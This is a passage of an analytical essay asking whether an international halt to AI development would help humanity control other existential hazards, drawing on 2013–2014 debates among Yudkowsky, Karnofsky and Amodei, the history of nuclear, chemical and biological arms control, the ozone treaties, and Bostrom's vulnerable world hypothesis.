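Now suppose that AI is unusually easy to halt, perhaps because so few companies make the chips, and weak worlds succeed 30% of the time. Then 240 weak worlds halt AI along with the 100 capable ones, so a world that halts AI has only about a 29% chance of being capable. But the same conditions may also make the halt easier for capable worlds. If they succeed 90% of the time, the chance rises to 43%.

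| How hard AI is to halt | Capable worlds that halt it (of 200) | Weak worlds that halt it (of 800) | Chance that a halted world is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, especially for weak worlds | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Easier for weak worlds only | 100 | 240 | 29% |
| Easier for both | 180 | 240 | 43% |

The result depends on the ratio of capable worlds' success rate to weak worlds' success rate. That ratio is ten in the first row, less than two in the second, and three in the third. If the two rates were equal, a halt would be no evidence of which kind of world ours is.

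A weak world might halt AI because it was lucky in its chip industry or badly frightened by an accident. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed another way in an exchange of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, asked whether a team using limited AI could become powerful enough to block general AI, for example through "an all-controlling world government". He thought the chance was worth taking seriously but well below 50%. Karnofsky described a team that develops superweapons, takes control of the world's resources and stops everyone else's AI projects. AI would have stopped in that world without any agreement among nations, so its survivors would be wrong to conclude that nations had learned to cooperate.

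How vulnerable humanity remains depends on its chance of controlling the next hazard. Suppose capable worlds would control it 80% of the time and weak worlds 20% of the time. Before anyone knows whether AI can be halted, the overall chance is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%. Learning that AI was halted raises this chance to 63% if halting it was hard (the first row), but only to 38% if it was easy (the second row).

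To add the causal route, suppose that reusing the treaty's institutions raises a weak world's chance from 20% to 40%, and a capable world's from 80% to 85%. The overall chance becomes 72% after a hard halt and 53% after an easy one. Here the new institutions help more after an easy halt, because more of the halted worlds are weak ones with a lot of room to improve. But a world that stopped AI by luck might be too disorganised to reuse anything, and would then gain much less.

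The more capable a civilisation was before it halted AI, the less the halt could add to its abilities. Someone who argues both that only a very capable civilisation could halt AI and that the halt would transform its abilities may therefore be counting the same ability twice, though each claim may be true to some degree.

The calculation also depends on "capable" being a single trait that helps with every hazard. If the ability to stop AI has little to do with the ability to stop a virus, success with AI is weak evidence of success with a virus, even when halts are hard. Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and others debated a similar question more than a decade ago.

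### Whether people rally behind safety

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei to discuss what MIRI should be doing. According to the summary MIRI published with everyone's approval, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Muehlhauser and Steinhardt said little on this point.

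In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky hypothesised that once people recognise a technology as dangerous, one can expect a good deal of seriousness and cooperation. He thought it was not hard to get powerful people's support after telling them that a technology had military implications. He did not claim to have established this, and he wanted someone to look up how earlier dangerous technologies had turned out.

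Yudkowsky brought up Leó Szilárd, who had persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously before the famous letter reached Roosevelt. He doubted that a modern president would pay attention to such a letter, a doubt he repeated in 2014. Karnofsky and Amodei responded by citing the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. People had investigated fears about it, even though Amodei considered them far less plausible than the wartime worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He added that NASA took seriously both asteroids and the danger that colliding space debris could make it very hard to launch anything into orbit.

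Amodei's other examples were about funding. He said that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and got $100 million for research, though he admitted that more than one letter was involved. This shows that a scientist can get a president's attention, but research funding is easier to grant than a restriction. Amodei also believed that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. That is closer to what a halt requires. Yudkowsky was not much impressed, because a single committee member can turn down a grant.

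He then ranked the dangers by how easily people can understand them. Asteroids were the easiest, followed by global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and finally Friendly AI. He thought governments could understand the first three dangers but not the last two. Even with viruses, he said, they knew that biotechnology was dangerous but not "how dangerous or which parts are dangerous", though Amodei thought that DARPA did know.

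Yudkowsky's ranking gives some support to the carry-over argument. If AI is the hardest of these dangers to understand, then governments that had understood it well enough to halt it should be able to understand viruses and nanotechnology. But AI may be easier to explain than Yudkowsky thought in 2013, in which case a halt would be weaker evidence that governments could understand the other dangers. Soares, his co-author, reports that he has had many encouraging conversations with elected officials since mid-2023. At one dinner, some guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.

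Events since 2013 have supported Karnofsky and Amodei's expectations about attention more than their expectations about useful action. Presidents and company heads now discuss superintelligence in public. But the carry-over argument depends on governments acting, and by December 2026 none had agreed to a limit on training.

It also matters which dangers are real. Yudkowsky said that the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had tried and failed to interest academics in its concerns. Amodei thought the institute was wrong about very small, very fast computers, because physics sets a minimum on the heat that ordinary computation must give off. Yudkowsky replied that the institute already had an answer in a kind of computing designed to avoid that heat. If Amodei was right, the academics had good reason not to take up the institute's concerns. People who take every warning seriously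 will stop more of the dangerous technologies, but they will also stop some harmless ones.

### Whether humanity has become better at strange emergencies

Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky returned to the subject in a January 2014 exchange about "weird emergencies". Karnofsky argued that the world had become better at handling these, citing the number of institutions that deal with unusual problems and the many people with enough money and freedom to think about them. He said MIRI and GiveWell were evidence of this, because he would have had much less chance of doing such work if he had been born twenty years earlier.

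These are all resources that society could use in an emergency, whereas Yudkowsky wanted evidence that it was actually handling emergencies better. His own evidence that it was not was rather thin. Besides his guess about how a president would treat Szilárd's letter, he mentioned slow progress in dismantling the nuclear weapons of the former Soviet republics. (Russia still had thousands of them, but Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up theirs by 1996.)

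Szilárd's letter is also a strange model for a halt. Yudkowsky called nuclear weapons a weird emergency that "actually did get handled", because one man saw the danger coming and the Manhattan Project followed. Ladish uses the same project as his leading example of what goes wrong without coordination, since its physicists built a terrible weapon for fear that Germany would build it first. Both descriptions are fair, because Roosevelt's government responded quickly and on a huge scale, but did so by building the bomb. A halt needs governments that can organise just as well *not* to build something. Wealth does not obviously make that easier, since richer countries have more inspectors but also more companies that could build the banned technology.

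Some tools that improve decisions in general work poorly against existential hazards. When Muehlhauser suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, Yudkowsky noted that they have trouble with existential risks because the market cannot pay out in most of the interesting scenarios. If humanity went extinct, no one could collect on a correct bet. Institutions that learn by correcting their mistakes have a similar problem, because no one can correct an existential catastrophe.

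A successful halt would supply some of the evidence that Yudkowsky asked for, because it would be an actual case of humanity recognising a strange danger and stopping it. One success would not show that humanity could do this with such dangers in general, but it would be stronger evidence than a count of charities.

### Hanson's objections

The carry-over argument matters only if there are other hazards that could destroy humanity. The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether there are when Ladish shared his essay on Facebook, and Ladish published their exchange. Hanson began with the title, in which Ladish claims that without coordination future technology *will* cause human extinction, and thought "will" was far too strong.

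Ladish replied that his key assumption was continued progress in areas such as computing and biotechnology. He could imagine technology not becoming dangerous enough to produce a black ball in the next 100 to 500 years, but he would be quite surprised if that were still true after 1,000 to 100,000 years.

Hanson objected that Ladish was assuming much more than that technology improves. Ladish agreed, saying he also expected humans to discover some self-sustaining process that would end in their extinction. This might be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself; an artificial organism that spreads out of control; or vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Hanson called this a strong assumption and "quite out of line with our prior experience with tech". Ladish agreed that it didn't fit past experience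 with technology, but said it did fit the history of evolution.

Hanson did not accept that either, saying that species tend to improve but do not tend to destroy themselves through a single improvement. Ladish answered that species do destroy themselves through many improvements, as when one becomes highly specialised and then dies out. Hanson pointed out that Ladish had not been talking about growing fragility through specialisation, and Ladish admitted that he had been a little pedantic. He preferred to cite episodes in which new kinds of organism replaced older ones. He thought humans might cause such a replacement themselves, because they can engineer new organisms and processes.

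Hanson had the stronger case on the word "will", since neither Ladish's analogy with evolution nor the list of possibilities shows that a black ball is certain to turn up. But Hanson's appeal to experience is limited too, because nobody would be alive to look back on a technology that killed everyone. A long run of harmless inventions is still some evidence that deadly ones are rare, though it is weaker evidence about new kinds of inventions, such as organisms designed to spread.

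If Hanson is right that such technologies are unlikely, the halted world may be fairly safe whether or not success with AI carries over. If Ladish is right, the length of the halt is very important. A halt would remove the intelligence explosion from his list but leave the other two. By his estimate, a century-long agreement might end before a black ball appeared. But Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that protects humanity for thousands of years, and Ladish would expect a black ball to appear in that time.

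## What earlier arms control shows about carry-over

Governments have tried to control one weapon after another for about a century, and their record is some evidence of whether success with one technology helps with the next.

In an early case of carry-over, diplomats drafting a ban on the use of poison gas in Geneva in 1925 accepted a Polish proposal to include germ weapons, even though armies had hardly begun to develop them. The addition required little of governments, because the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of these weapons and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. Over the next forty years, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States still developed germ weapons.

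### Nuclear inspection

One of the most ambitious plans for controlling a technology was the American proposal that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An Atomic Development Authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. No country would be able to veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

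The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls afterwards. It had no bomb yet, and under Baruch's timetable it would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Authority as one precedent for an international body that would develop advanced AI and share access to it. A design can evidently carry over from one technology to another even if nobody built the original.

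Governments settled for something much weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes nuclear power and checks that civilian material stays in civilian use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, expanded its inspection role. Under the treaty, five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. All the other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material.

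The inspectors work like auditors. They take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure. If a plant started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should have 90 kg. If the inspectors find only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA assumes is enough to make a bomb.

Nuclear inspections work only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Governments responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it.

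In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread, as did American and Soviet alliances, which gave many countries less reason to want a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals have fared worse. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's arsenal. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready.

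### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, owed a good deal to nuclear diplomacy. Essentially the same Geneva committee that negotiated it had negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few years earlier. Both treaties made the American, British and Soviet governments their official custodians and provided for a conference to review how the treaty was working.

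The states that wrote the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not copy the inspections into it. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, compares the convention to "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

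The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the start. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation at the centre of a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect Soviet facilities. They began to understand the programme's size only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

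In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government dropped the old Soviet objection to foreign inspectors. It accepted them at missile sites under a treaty with the United States, and agreed in principle to short-notice inspections of chemical weapons sites. The new leadership in Moscow was an obvious common cause of both changes, so they don't show that agreement on one weapon led to agreement on the other. The same government also kept its biological weapons programme running in secret, so its willingness to open missile bases was no guide to what it was doing with biological weapons.

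The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the verification system that the BWC lacks. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The system of declarations, routine visits and a permanent technical agency closely resembles the IAEA's, so inspection probably did carry over from nuclear to chemical weapons.

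Diplomats then tried to extend it to biology. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol to give the BWC declarations, visits and an agency of its own. After three years, even the heading "Voluntary Visits" in their draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1998) was still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets.

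The BWC has far fewer resources today than the two inspectorates in this table. Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that its annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) lists a secretariat of five officials and an intern. The table's figures for the two inspectorates are approximate and describe the mid-2020s.

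| Weapons | Organisation | Staff | Yearly budget | What inspectors can count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA | About 2,500 | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for inspection | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium |
| Chemical | OPCW | About 500 | Over €80 million | Tonnes of chemicals, and the factories that make them |
| Biological | A support unit with no inspectors | 5 and an intern | $1.4 million (Ord's figure) | Nothing, since there are no inspections |

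Even the better-funded agencies are short of money. The OPCW (2025) says that freezing its budget while prices and salaries rise has an "unsustainable" effect.

### Why biology is harder to inspect

Fighting with chemical weapons takes tonnes of them, made from ingredients that inspectors can trace, but a biological weapon can start from a vial in a freezer. Given unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after one day (2⁴⁸), so auditing for missing kilograms would be little use. Equipment is no better as a clue, because fermenters also make vaccines. The BWC permits work on dangerous germs for peaceful and protective purposes, so inspectors who found anthrax in a laboratory would still have to work out what it was for.

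Inspections can sometimes uncover a biological weapons programme. After the Gulf War, the Security Council sent a special commission to Iraq to look for biological and chemical weapons while the IAEA looked for nuclear ones. Its inspectors went through import records and found that Iraq had bought far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used, and that tonnes of it were missing. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. The inspectors needed four years to get that admission from a defeated country under sanctions, and few governments would accept inspection on those terms.

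Commercial interests also contributed to the difference. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, while drug companies feared that inspectors would learn their secrets. This leaves some room for the carry-over argument, because a halt to unfriendly AI might make governments and companies more willing to let inspectors in, even though it would not make germs easier to count. In 2001 the negotiators had a detailed draft but lacked American consent.

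Chemical inspectors also struggle to detect small quantities. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Britain accuses them of helping to develop the Novichok nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England in 2018, and a chemical that it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies responsibility for both. Making enough poison to kill one person doesn't require a factory, so a system designed to find stockpiles may easily miss it.

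An AI halt would resemble the nuclear and chemical treaties more than the biological one, because its inspectors would count chips, which are at least as easy to count as missiles. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", which is true of what AI systems can do but not of the chips they run on. The inspectors would therefore become expert in counting hardware, the kind of inspection that has been least useful for biology.

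### The biological talks in 2026

Governments began another attempt to strengthen the BWC in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on seven subjects, including verification. At the end of the group's August 2026 session, officials calculated that delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group had one session left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December, before reporting to the next review conference in 2027.

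The last few per cent of the report contained some of the hardest questions, including trade restrictions and the role of consensus. Delegates had also argued in August about whether verification arrangements could be legally binding. Unless they agreed on the whole report, they would not be bound by the parts they had already accepted. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. In a United Nations transcript of his speech, he says his conference is still the only one of its kind under any of these conventions to have ended in consensus.

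A successful report from the current talks would set up one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, and would lead to a further group on verification, but it would not send inspectors anywhere. One proposal for that group's agenda, according to a United Nations transcript, covers germs and toxins, their quantities, equipment and means of delivery. These are sensible subjects, but negotiators were already discussing verification in the 1990s. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, was worried that governments might not be able to carry out some decisions until the 2032 review conference.

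The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats this promise as an unexpected political opening. In the August 2026 talks, however, American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding". AI could help members compare and interpret information, but it could not create a verification system that they have not agreed to, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains.

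Other governments have also been difficult. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. In December 2025 the BWC's members closed their three-day annual meeting on the first day after failing to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The following April the Russian official Dmitry Medvedev accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. He offered no documentary evidence, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes, and the BWC has no inspectors to check the accusation.

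The diplomats are also overstretched. In August, several delegations had only one person available most of the time and could not follow every discussion. A treaty on AI would compete for the same people.

Few countries have built biological weapons, however, and CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit. A widely shared rule can evidently restrain governments that have little desire to break it. This is less reassuring for existential technologies, because a single violator might be enough to cause a catastrophe if a hazard such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) could spread without limit.

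### Extending a standard to new technologies

The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It began by limiting a few related chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members later added many more substances and turned most of the limits into complete phase-outs. They can tighten the limits on a listed gas by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, and the new limits bind every member. A fund helps poorer members comply. Every country in the United Nations has joined.

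In 2016 members extended the protocol to climate change. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not harm the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate more than a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades. More than 160 countries have joined.

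The Kigali Amendment on HFCs had nearly everything in its favour. The gases came from the same industry as CFCs, substitutes were becoming available, and the fund and the national ozone offices already existed. Most importantly, the protocol had helped create the problem by leading companies to switch to HFCs. Even so, the amendment came into force only in 2019, ten years after island states first proposed the change. Some governments objected that a treaty about ozone should not regulate greenhouse gases, and a biotechnology company could similarly object to being regulated under a treaty on chips.

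The ozone regime gave climate negotiators a good template and a recent success, but their results were much worse. In the 1990s they borrowed its approach, agreeing first on a general convention and then on a protocol that set binding cuts for rich countries. The United States never ratified that protocol, signed in Kyoto in 1997, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. A few dozen companies made CFCs, whereas nearly everyone burns fossil fuels.

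Ozone scientists also have a much easier task than anyone looking for a secret laboratory, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They noticed the increase in air samples taken far from any factory, and later traced much of it to eastern China, where it soon stopped. An engineered virus could expose its makers in this way only after it had escaped.

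Setting standards has been similarly difficult under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which is designed to let governments add new kinds of weapon to it. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely adopted them. In November 2026 they failed to do the same for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules, but the conference agreed only to keep talking until 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement, and several leading military powers want to build these weapons.

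The ozone treaty's voting rule may therefore matter as much as its subject. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would also need consensus, so either the United States or China could keep biology out of the treaty.

### People who moved from one weapon to another

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped bring together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences became a private channel for discussing arms control. The scientists began with nuclear weapons, but devoted a 1959 conference to chemical and biological ones. In the 1960s a Pugwash study group tried out inspections at microbiology laboratories in several European countries, well before governments were ready to consider them.

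Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, is an even better example. He spent the summer of 1963 at the American government's arms control agency, which first assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe. He felt he had little to add there and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. On a visit to the army's biological laboratories, he heard that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason for the United States to avoid them, since it already had nuclear weapons and had no interest in showing poorer countries a cheaper way to destroy cities.

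Matthew Meselson helped to organise a petition by thousands of scientists and wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, a Harvard acquaintance who had become President Nixon's national security adviser. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, which opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention. Meselson seems to have made a real difference, though there were other causes. The defence secretary had asked for a review, and an army nerve gas test that apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 had embarrassed the government. Meselson later worked for the ban on chemical weapons too.

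This only partly supports the premise about leaders. Meselson had influence because he had scientific standing and happened to know Kissinger, not because he had solved the nuclear problem, which nobody had. And Nixon could give up germ weapons partly because nuclear weapons remained uncontrolled and he could rely on his own to deter an attack.

Scientists could also use their influence to promote weapons. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, helped persuade his government that the new genetic science could produce better biological weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew just as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was coming into force.

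Meselson himself was slow to accept that the Soviet Union was cheating. In the 1980s he found the official Soviet story, that bad meat had caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, plausible. After the Soviet Union fell he led a team to the city, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. He deserves credit for checking, but people who have worked hard for a treaty may not be the first to notice when someone breaks it.

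Meyer, who chairs the biological talks, was also among the ambassadors pressing for rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026. He has carried his concern from one technology to another, as the carry-over argument predicts, and both sets of talks require consensus. After the weapons talks, he said that "diplomats are very slow."

### How far the comparison goes

Earlier arms control offers only about half a dozen cases, and they are not independent, because the same few governments negotiated most of them during the same decades. A change of mind in Washington or Moscow could affect several treaties at once.

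None of these earlier agreements was a worldwide halt to a profitable, general-purpose technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and encouraged everyone else to build reactors. CFCs were profitable, but they were a small part of the economy and manufacturers could replace them. Biological weapons were not profitable, and many generals doubted their value. These weaker agreements did not spread to other technologies, but that is only moderate evidence that a much stronger agreement on AI would also fail to spread.

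A halt might also show that governments can cooperate without knowing where the danger begins, which none of these treaties required. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups of people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When the players did not know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Regulators of biology face the same kind of uncertainty.

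But Mengesha also describes how people working in nuclear safety and in pandemic preparedness developed separate arrangements for raising the alarm, and built trust over decades of practice. Officials can quickly copy a procedure for reporting an accident, but they would need much longer to find out whether their counterparts abroad will use it.

The Baruch Plan would have been the best precedent if it had been adopted. An authority that owned the world's uranium mines might have gone on to take charge of dangerous biology, or it might have dealt only with uranium for the next eighty years.

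## Which technologies need which kind of control

Nuclear inspection is feasible because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, physics is different, and Szilárd discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

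Szilárd could not keep this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. The American government might ban nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, but some of the students thrown out of their courses would guess the reason, and scientists in other countries would discover it independently. Governments could then confiscate glass and batteries, though bits of glass would lie around for decades. Even in this version, which Bostrom calls optimistic, he expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

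### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn of inventions contains at least one black ball, which nobody could put back once it was drawn. In its exact form, it says that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

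- Limited preventive policing: no state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a serious crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. These few are the "apocalyptic residual".

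He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, 15% is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza.

Bostrom's threshold is still far below an existential catastrophe, since about seven billion people would survive and might rebuild. He chose it because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic measures, and a disaster well short of extinction might. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but most of his paper is about the weaker one. Someone could therefore accept the weaker hypothesis and still think that no technology except AI is likely to end humanity's future.

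The hypothesis is also conditional. It predicts devastation for a world that stays in the default condition, and Bostrom says it "does not imply that civilization is doomed". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It therefore gives the undefeated-hazard argument less support than its name suggests. Under the hypothesis, how vulnerable a world remains after halting AI depends on how far the halt has moved it out of the default condition. A worldwide treaty would be a big step in global governance, at least in one field. It would do much less to improve the policing of individuals, and the apocalyptic residual would be as large as before.

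### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves, would very probably devastate it. A more destructive technology can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a germ in that time that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

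A Type-1 vulnerability calls mainly for preventive policing, because the threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want such destruction, for example by persuasion, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%.

For example, suppose 10,000 people would each carry out one attack, and nobody knows how many attacks it would take to devastate civilisation. The number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the number of attackers to 5,000 helps only if devastation takes more than 5,000 attacks. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30% of the last range, so the chance that the cut helps is about 7.5%.

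In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong reasons to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower had enough well-protected missiles, many of them in submarines, to retaliate after a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have survived more or less unharmed, so in any crisis both sides would have been afraid to wait.

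Type-2a vulnerabilities need global governance, such as a ban on the weapons with inspectors to enforce it, because the danger comes from governments themselves. Better policing at home would not solve the problem and could even make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Making governments friendlier to each other would also help a great deal, because there are so few of them to win over. Bostrom notes that the option of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

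In a Type-2b danger, a great many people each contribute a little to the harm. In Bostrom's "worse global warming", greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory makes a noticeable difference, but each gains by continuing to emit. Bostrom thinks a private gain worth less than 1% of a person's income might tempt half the world. The remedy is again global governance, so that every country accepts and enforces limits. Governments would not have to catch each polluter in advance, because emissions take years to build up.

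The last type, Type-0, is an accident that nobody wanted or saw coming. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts turning ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible. A case counts as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even when perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Preventing such an accident takes foresight, because treaties and policing don't protect people from a mistake they all share.

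### Which type an AI halt resembles

In an endnote, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is a typical Type-2a remedy, in which two rivals each promise not to do what the other fears and let inspectors check. Its methods should therefore be most useful against other dangers that come from powerful states.

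Nuclear deterrence may already be weakening. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that some of the "superweapons" AI could help a state build might erode mutual assured destruction. Bostrom cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and data processing threaten the deterrents of countries with small nuclear arsenals. A halt would slow the developments that depend on more advanced AI. It would also leave Washington and Beijing with inspectors and a secure way to share intelligence, which they could use in talks about the other threats to deterrence. But Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, would not have a seat on the treaty's original Executive Council.

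| Type and example | Main control needed | What an AI halt could contribute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police | Experience of restricting research, and pressure on states that refuse | A way to notice one person using common materials |
| Type-2a: safe first strike | Global governance | Inspectors, shared intelligence and enforcement | An agreement on the weapon itself, with every state that has it |
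| Type-2b: worse global warming | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement | Experience of negotiation, and sanctions | Limits that millions of firms and households would accept |
| Type-0: surprising strangelets | Foresight | Experts who can change a rule in days, and a precedent for stopping before there is proof | Knowing which experiment is dangerous |

AI may not stay in the Type-2a row. Scher and colleagues warn that if the efficiency of training methods kept tripling each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them.

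By a rough calculation, a home computer a tenth as fast as an H100 could perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year of constant use. At the threefold rate, in a little over five years that would be enough to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves now. A model at that limit might not be dangerous, and the treaty's research restrictions might stop the trend. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify AI agreements by controlling hardware, does not cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

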